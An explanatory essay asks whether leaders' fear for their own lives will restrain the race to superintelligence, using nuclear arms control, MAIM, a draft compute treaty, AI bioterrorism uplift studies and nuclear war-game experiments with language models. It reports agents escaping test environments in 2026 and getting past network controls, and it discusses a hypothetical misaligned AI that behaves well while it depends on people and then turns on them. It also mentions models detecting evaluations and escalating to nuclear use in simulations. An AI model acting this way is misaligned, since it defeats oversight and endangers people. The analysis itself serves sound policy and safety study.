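Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The worst version involves superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work. If nobody could stop such a system, leaders in Beijing would be in as much danger as leaders in Washington, whichever of them had built it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, makes the best-known argument that this shared danger will lead to cooperation. In Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he says that countries cooperate when their interests align, and that all of them want to stop AI from taking over. He expects that any country that found a way to do so would gladly share it. According to Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, Hinton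 hopes the United States and China will see that they are "all in the same boat", and cites American and Soviet arms control agreements as a precedent.

A government gives up much less by sharing a safety method than by stopping work. Klyman and Piliero (2024) say in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon. But sharing safety methods might not slow anyone down. Stafford and colleagues suggest, based on a model, that safety work can even increase the risk, because developers who feel safer may release less mature systems sooner.

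Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want governments to stop building superintelligence. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. They expect leaders to keep to a ban on superintelligence for the same reason, out of fear for their own lives.

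This is an almost pure case of the theory of leader exposure. The theory explains restraint between nuclear-armed enemies fairly well, though it could not fully explain American restraint in Korea and Vietnam. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, it should predict restraint over superintelligence even better. A ruler might survive a nuclear war in a bunker. In a podcast interview, Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), Soares says that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that a superintelligence transforming the planet would not.

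### Would leaders see the danger in time?

Leaders are most likely to hold back when a danger is certain, would come soon, and follows from a decision they can recognise, and when their advisers and rivals also believe in it. The danger of a nuclear attack on a well-armed enemy meets all four conditions fairly well, although leaders have disagreed about whether a small nuclear war would escalate.

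| Is the harm... | Nuclear attack on an armed rival | Building AI that may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Certain? | Very likely, if the rival's forces survive | Many worried experts say 10 to 25 per cent |
| Immediate? | Missiles can arrive within about half an hour | It might come years later, or never |
| Traceable to one decision? | Yes, the order to launch | No, many companies and governments contribute |
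| Agreed upon? | Broadly | No |

Hinton puts the chance that AI will end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). In August 2026 he told reporters that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, about 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

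Soares compares these numbers to a bridge with a 25 per cent chance of collapsing, which any city would close. That is a good argument about what governments ought to do, but national leaders have sometimes accepted risks as large. President Kennedy thought the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis was above 25 per cent, and still blockaded the island. He thought backing down also carried serious risks, and leaders now say the same about losing an AI race.

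Soares thinks AI could cross a critical threshold this year or in ten years, and that developers may not recognise it beforehand. An elected leader could see the investment and military advantages of AI within a single term, and might leave office before anything went wrong.

Governments would also find it hard to tell which decision to avoid. Developers make AI more capable through a long series of larger training runs and better methods, and each step looks much like the last, which did no great harm. In most countries the government does not take these steps itself. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

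The experts disagree too. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, spoke on the same panel as Hinton in August and objected to "doomerism", though she also warned that AI could do harm if people used it badly. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds Yudkowsky and Soares's argument unsettled. But leaders need not agree about extinction to take precautions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause it, but still supports guarding against the worst case. The book's website quotes him in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*

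### How large would the risk have to be?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless government might build superintelligence if it expected a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think the risk is much higher than that, so their argument depends on persuading leaders of this.

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, and each system has the same independent chance of killing everyone in both countries. Each leader values that outcome at −100. If everyone survives, each leader values being the only country with a system at 20, being the only one without a system at −15, and both or neither having one at 0. These values are invented. The table shows the average result for one of the two countries.

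| Decision | Each system has a 10% risk | Each system has a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | 8 | −16 |
| Only the rival builds | −23.5 | −40.5 |
| Both build | −19 | −51 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, this country does better by building, whether or not the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. At 30 per cent, each does better by holding back, even if the other goes ahead. With these values, the best choice changes at a risk of around 15 to 17 per cent. Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent is for AI as a whole, but two leaders who both took a range like that seriously could make opposite decisions.

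In the example, a leader who decides not to build AI still faces the whole risk from the rival's system and also falls behind, whereas a leader who decides not to launch nuclear weapons avoids the retaliation that the launch would have caused. Holding back alone therefore provides less safety with AI than with nuclear weapons, which makes an agreement more important.

Game theorists call the 10 per cent case a prisoner's dilemma. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth applies it to the United States and China, each of which keeps developing AI because it expects the other to cheat. Players who face the dilemma repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and Kluth thinks this is how Cold War deterrence became stable. He doubts the same will happen with AI, because the technology changes so quickly. Players also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them, which they might do after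 many small failures of control but could not do if an AI killed everyone.

### Tens of thousands of warheads

Governments prepared for nuclear war even though they feared it. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile later reached roughly 40,000. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, cited in a Cato Institute article, observed that no American official in 1950 could have imagined such arsenals existing without a world war.

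According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the United States at first enlarged its nuclear stockpile to protect its lead. The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their arsenals only after new weapons had made deterrence unstable. They could wait because a stored warhead, accidents aside, does nothing until somebody orders its use. A leader could build the weapon and put off the more important decision of whether to use it.

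A government can build nuclear weapons and then decide not to use them, but AI could escape control while its developers were still training or testing it, before any leader had decided to use it. North Korea is therefore a poor example for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Its leaders have not used nuclear weapons, but they did build them, despite sanctions and the threat of attack. If building the first bomb had carried a high risk of killing everyone, their decision not to use it would not have reduced that risk.

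Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because they can harm people without an order to attack. The Soviet Union kept making them even after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

More capable AI also brings benefits until it fails. Klyman and Piliero explain that countries can have nuclear electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that use this distinction to keep civilian nuclear programmes from being used to make bombs. No similar line separates useful AI from dangerous AI. A system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a system capable of running a company or planning a military campaign might be capable of escaping human control. The Institute for Law & AI reports that many leaders expect a decisive military advantage from artificial general intelligence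 (AGI), which is AI that can do most valuable human work.

Soares replies that countries could stop the race to superintelligence and still keep chatbots, self-driving cars and narrower AI for medicine. Ordinary people would then give up less under a ban, but a general who wants the next, more capable system because it might win a war would still have to go without it.

Governments have sometimes agreed to stop making something harmful. Soares gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer. But scientists had measured that damage, and industry could develop substitutes. Governments do not yet have equally clear evidence about the dangers of superintelligence, and there is no obvious substitute for its military advantages.

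### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then sorted the works into four groups: the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

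Many of these works warn against copying nuclear policy directly. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to inspect. AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did, and private companies lead its development. Researchers often add that governments have no consensus about the danger of AI comparable to the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

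Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because nuclear strategy provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, failed policies show what to avoid, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make similar proposals for AI easier to discuss. This defence is sensible, but it doesn't show that governments will be as restrained with AI as they were with nuclear weapons. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so her sample leaves out many people who think the comparison is useless.

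Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what governments do with AI rather than the technology itself. Their examples include the 2015 pledge by Obama and Xi not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, and a 1972 agreement to limit dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships. This approach suits the problem of deliberate misuse, but a government that promises to use AI responsibly may still build a system it cannot control. Their suggestion that governments notify each other before large training runs would help more with loss of control.

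The same weakness applies to an agreement that The Korea Times cites as a precedent for cooperation. In November 2024, Washington and Beijing agreed not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Each government gave up something it had little reason to want, and both could keep building more capable AI.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest nuclear precedent for a ban on building superintelligence is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over every dangerous stage of nuclear work, including the supply of uranium. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first.

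The plan failed within months. According to Hatz, researchers attribute this to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its bomb project while the Americans, who already knew how to make a bomb, kept their weapons until the end of the process.

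China could see a freeze on AI in the same way. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares, pointed out that it would leave the United States ahead, China a little behind and everyone else further behind. Soares suggested letting the others catch up on safer uses such as self-driving cars and giving them remote access to American chips. These measures would share some of AI's benefits but might not reassure a government that fears American military superiority.

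The history also suggests that a shared danger is not enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and knew that a nuclear arms race would be dangerous, but they reached no agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues think that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

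### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed a different solution in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks told The Washington Times (2025) that Cold War deterrence was one of the models for their strategy.

Under MAIM, governments spy on one another's most advanced AI projects. If one government seems about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals sabotage its project. They might begin with a cyberattack on the computers training the system, then attack power plants or data centres if that failed. Each government knows this, so in theory none tries to race ahead. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments are already in roughly this situation.

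Under MAIM, leaders would face the threat of an attack on their data centres, which is more concrete than the danger of AI escaping. A leader may doubt that AI will ever escape, but a destroyed data centre is an immediate loss with an obvious cause. But that loss is much smaller than a nuclear war, and is more likely to hurt a leader's budget than to kill the leader. Some governments might accept the risk, or put their data centres underground.

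The most serious difficulty is knowing when to attack. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, but nobody can reliably tell how close a training run is to producing superintelligence. A government could start a war over a harmless project by attacking too early, or wait until it was too late to stop a dangerous one. Critics also complain that a plan based on spying, sabotage and bombing looks more like a hot war than a cold one, and that a moratorium was dismissed too easily.

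Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme are a partial precedent for attacks on AI projects. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous. Baum and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, suggest that rivals could coexist more peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats were believable, they would deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

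As Fujimoto and Benz define it, MAIM also aims mainly to prevent one country from dominating the others. Two governments could avoid provoking each other by advancing at the same speed and still lose control of their systems. To prevent that, each would have to treat the other's progress as dangerous even when it gave neither an advantage.

### A draft treaty

Soares regards sabotage as a fallback if a treaty fails, and war as a last resort. In November 2025, his MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others published the text of a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

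The draft limits how much computation developers may use to train a system, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would have forbidden it. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because those could produce more capable systems without more computing. People could still use existing models.

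Verification would rely on chips, because training an advanced system takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones that few companies can make. Coalition governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were training new systems or only running approved ones.

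Other researchers disagree about how well this could work. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. A trained model is also a file that someone can copy, so a single leak could defeat the controls on training.

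Scharre and Lamberth's conditions for successful arms control suggest that the draft is weakest on whether governments would want it, since they rarely want to give up a technology they consider militarily valuable. An agreement must also be feasible, which in their view depends on whether states can define what they are banning, comply with the ban, check on one another, and persuade enough countries to join. The draft does fairly well here, since a computing limit is a clear number and the United States and China dominate the industry. But the number would need revising as training methods improved.

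Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead and could help authoritarian governments. In 2025 they estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so they want the rules to apply everywhere.

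### Pauses and promises in 2026

AI companies held back in 2026, after some of their agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past network controls, OpenAI halted more work on its most capable models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

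These pauses are evidence against a purely pessimistic reading of history, because they limited building as well as use. But they were temporary, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It is also hard to tell whether the companies paused because of the danger, since an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product and a legal liability. Historians have the same difficulty explaining why armies avoided poison gas.

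In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of work across the industry, and finally cooperating internationally. Anthropic would take the first step on its own, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to accept outside evaluators too.

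A single government's restraint has sometimes led to a treaty. IGCC's *Five questions on what history can teach us about today's nuclear world* recounts how Kennedy announced in 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and how it signed a treaty banning such tests with Britain and the Soviet Union a couple of months later. But other countries could detect those tests from far away, and the three governments could continue testing underground. A secret AI training run is harder to detect, and Amodei, unlike Kennedy, cannot make commitments for a government.

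President Trump refused to slow down and called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would make the United States lose the race. Hinton rejects this argument for racing, as 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reports, but the argument makes sense if leaders think the rival is more dangerous than the technology.

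On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal safety controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court. It could make the companies more careful, but it does not require any of them to stop building more capable systems.

China's leaders have been more willing to talk about the danger. In June President Xi warned of a "loss of control", and in July he said that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* finds some hope in this, because no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. But China has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees them as an American attempt to stay ahead, which is much the same objection the Soviet Union had to the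 Baruch Plan. Amodei gave Beijing some reason for this suspicion by also writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible.

The two governments did agree to keep talking. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. The channel could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not limit what either side builds.

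The behaviour of company leaders is perhaps the best evidence against relying on self-preservation. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and he would be in as much danger as anyone else, but his company keeps building more capable AI. Elon Musk has said that the race would go on without him. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports Hinton's harsher view that Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks and care more about money. Soares thinks many people in the industry would prefer everyone to stop. If he is right, they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma rather than simply being greedy, and an enforceable agreement could change their behaviour, though another warning about the danger probably would not.

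Hinton compares the escapes of 2026 to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He predicts a worse accident, an AI "Chernobyl", by the end of 2027, such as a huge power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. He thinks the world would recover and that its leaders, except Trump, would finally pay attention. A disaster like that would settle some of the disagreement about whether the danger is real. But the Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima had already shown what nuclear weapons could do, and governments took another 22 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

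## What restrains attackers who do not fear the consequences?

Terrorists and cults have no country to lose, yet they have killed far fewer people with biological and chemical weapons than many experts feared. Few of them wanted mass death, and those who did lacked the skill to cause it. AI could supply that skill, though the best trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, found that they gave beginners at most modest help. An AI system that attacked for its own ends could not catch a disease, but for now it would need people to keep its computers running.

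### A cult that kept trying

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose founder, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a world war that his followers would survive. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) says the group had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and that no other group had by then tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to win influence through elections. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, members spread botulinum toxin that year near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American military bases. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no person was hurt.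 Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that these failures did not dissuade the cult.

Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). Other counts give 12 or 14 deaths. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the attackers abandoned their original plan for releasing the gas, and that this plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

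Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of the cult's weapons. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he attributes the difference to the kind of skill needed. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that the cult's scientists did not have. A lack of practical skill also held back many state programmes.

Fear seems to have done little to restrain Aum's leaders. The police were preparing to raid the cult when it attacked the subway. Asahara apparently hoped the attack would disrupt them, so the danger to him probably hastened it. The raids went ahead and ended the weapons programmes. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

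Aum therefore lacked skill and also ran out of time. Nobody knows whether its biologists would have succeeded with another five years. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult a key data point because there are hardly any similar groups to compare it with, but a single case cannot show how hard another group would find the same work.

### Few people want everyone dead

Even Aum expected its own members to survive, but an omnicidal attacker, one who wants to kill everybody, would not mind that nobody can control whom a virus infects.

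Attackers who do not fear the consequences seem to be very rare, and the known ones had little scientific skill. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. The large bombs that he and his accomplice left in the school cafeteria failed to explode, and the 13 people they killed that day all died of gunshot wounds.

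People with the skills to carry out a biological attack almost never want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine, according to Transformer, but Olvera counts only one fatal biological attack by terrorists since the 1980s. In that attack, anthrax sent through the American post in 2001 killed five people. The FBI blamed an army scientist, who killed himself before any trial. Some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, so the sender was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

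How much protection this gives depends on how many people have the ability. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans could misuse the genetic code of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more in industry. Michael Montague, who made stricter assumptions about skill and unsupervised access to a laboratory, estimated 40 to 70.

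The rarity of people who want to start a pandemic is good protection only while few people are able to start one. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would do it if they could. If 70 people had the ability, the chance that any of them wanted to use it would be less than one in 10,000. If 10,000 people had it, the chance would be about 1 per cent. If AI gave the ability to 100 million people, about 100 of them would want to use it.

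In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei worries that powerful AI would give expertise to malicious people of average ability, and that there may be many of them. Years of scientific training probably screen out many unstable or violent people, and a chatbot that replaced the training would also remove the screening.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* includes a scenario in which the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. Lone attackers have never caused such an epidemic, so the starting figure of 0.15 per cent is a judgment.

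### A trial with 153 beginners

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability from using an AI system. The best public test of it is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus.

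Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
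| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first difference is between four people and five, and neither difference is statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made success somewhat less likely, or more than twice as likely.

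The AI group did get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the stage. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from written advice. The models also often made mistakes that a beginner was unlikely to notice.

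This is reassuring about the models and users in the trial, but it cannot rule out a large effect. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a working laboratory and all their supplies, and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies and combine the tasks, and AI might help with these steps more or less than it helped with the laboratory work in the trial.

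The trial ended in August 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. No comparable published trial seems to have used models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Developers and sceptics

AI companies have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied its stricter safeguards but did not think the model needed the next level, and said it was unsure how its test results translated into real help for attackers. In June, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed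 the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

These are companies' judgments of their own products. A developer might understate a danger to release a model, or exaggerate it because a dangerous model sounds impressive. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also says that it is unclear how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, still hold attackers back.

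Opinion has shifted quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions saw no immediate risk in a December 2024 review. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Hong's trial shows why such a score may overstate how much the model would help a beginner. Unlike an expert, a beginner often doesn't know which questions to ask and can't spot a wrong answer.

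Olvera's sceptical case relies less on what AI cannot do than on what attackers would choose. She accepts that AI makes some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but points out that it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so most attackers would still choose one of those. This is convincing for attackers who want a political result, but it leaves out the rare attacker who wants a pandemic. She also thinks laboratory robots could eventually reduce the skill needed to make a biological weapon.

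Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worry more about people who are already skilled than about beginners. In tests by Google and Anthropic, AI generally sped up experts' research but often confused novices. If that pattern holds, AI would at first make the few capable people more dangerous, helping a disgruntled virologist more than a novice like Eric Harris. In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* found experts still fiercely divided over the size of the danger.

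Governments can act before this dispute is settled. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes an attack harder to carry out even for someone who does not fear punishment. In February 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to require these checks. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted by Transformer, says most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

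### An attacker that cannot catch a disease

A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might itself have the goal of killing people, or might pursue other goals without regard to whether people died. A pathogen could not infect it, so the reason Nixon gave for renouncing biological weapons, that an epidemic might spread everywhere, would not deter it.

But AI software runs on hardware that people maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 specialised chips, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it could not replace broken parts. The chips also need electricity from power stations, which need fuel and staff. Making the most advanced chips requires factories in Taiwan, machines from a single Dutch company,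 and thousands of other suppliers.

An AI system that killed everyone this year would therefore probably lose most of its electricity within days or weeks. A few computers might run for years on solar panels and batteries, but nobody would be left to make replacements. The system would have a strong reason to leave people alive if its goals required it to keep operating. This is a form of leader exposure in which the harm reaches the attacker through its supply chain.

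Nobody knows how long this restraint will last. It would end when machines could mine, manufacture, generate power and repair one another without human help. That might take decades if factories change at their usual pace, but it could happen much sooner if AI speeds up robotics research. Companies would have commercial reasons to build these machines, so a hostile AI system might only have to wait for them.

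A patient AI system would also have a reason to behave well while it still depended on people, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them. The long record of nuclear restraint is weak evidence for a similar reason, because nobody knows what leaders would have done if they had been safe from retaliation.

An AI system's dependence on people protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects any particular person. The system would need enough workers to run its power stations and factories, but it might pay or threaten them while killing people elsewhere. Dependence also would not restrain a system that misjudged what it needed, or one whose goals did not require it to keep running after it had finished a task.

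### What would deter an AI?

To deter an AI system, people would have to threaten something it values. Harold Brown and Cyrus Vance disagreed about what Soviet leaders valued most, but both could assume that those leaders wanted to live and to keep their country. Nobody can safely assume that an AI system wants to survive. It may care only about a task, or about something its developers have not noticed.

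People also have to be able to carry out the threat. A government that threatened to shut down a hostile AI system would have to find every copy of it, including any that the system had sent to computers in other countries. It would have to do this after an attack that might have killed the people responsible for the shutdown. Governments solved the equivalent problem for nuclear weapons with submarines and protected command posts. For AI, the equivalent might be a way to cut the power to data centres without relying on any computer network.

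People would also need to know who had attacked them. An epidemic might look natural for weeks, and investigators might never learn that an AI system had helped start it. A system that expected to go undetected would have little reason to fear even severe punishment.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American nuclear strategy, stressed that a threat works only if the enemy believes that complying will spare it. AI developers routinely retrain or replace their models, so a system that disliked this would expect it whether or not it attacked, and threatening to delete the system would do little to deter it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would gain from peace and could lose those gains in a conflict.

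The proposal would give an AI system something to lose, which deterrence requires, but it would also give money and legal protection to a system that might be hostile. It assumes that the system could pursue its goals by trading with people. A system that wanted all the land and energy for itself might accept the bargain only until it was strong enough to break it.

### Language models in nuclear war games

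There is some evidence about how current AI models treat mass-casualty weapons, mostly from simulated wars in which a model plays or advises a national leader. These studies do not test whether a model would attack people for reasons of its own.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first well-known studies, which date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries and found that most of them escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in these studies are long out of date.

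In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

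In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
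| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended war games, but in every game where it faced defeat by a fixed turn. Human leaders are also most worrying near the end of a losing war. But the officials in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied were reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all, whereas Payne told Axios that the models used them "routinely" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

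The rules of Payne's game explain part of this. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more forceful action, so escalation was a good way to win. The game also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more violent action, never a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 of these accidents. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The only all-out war that a model chose deliberately was Gemini's.

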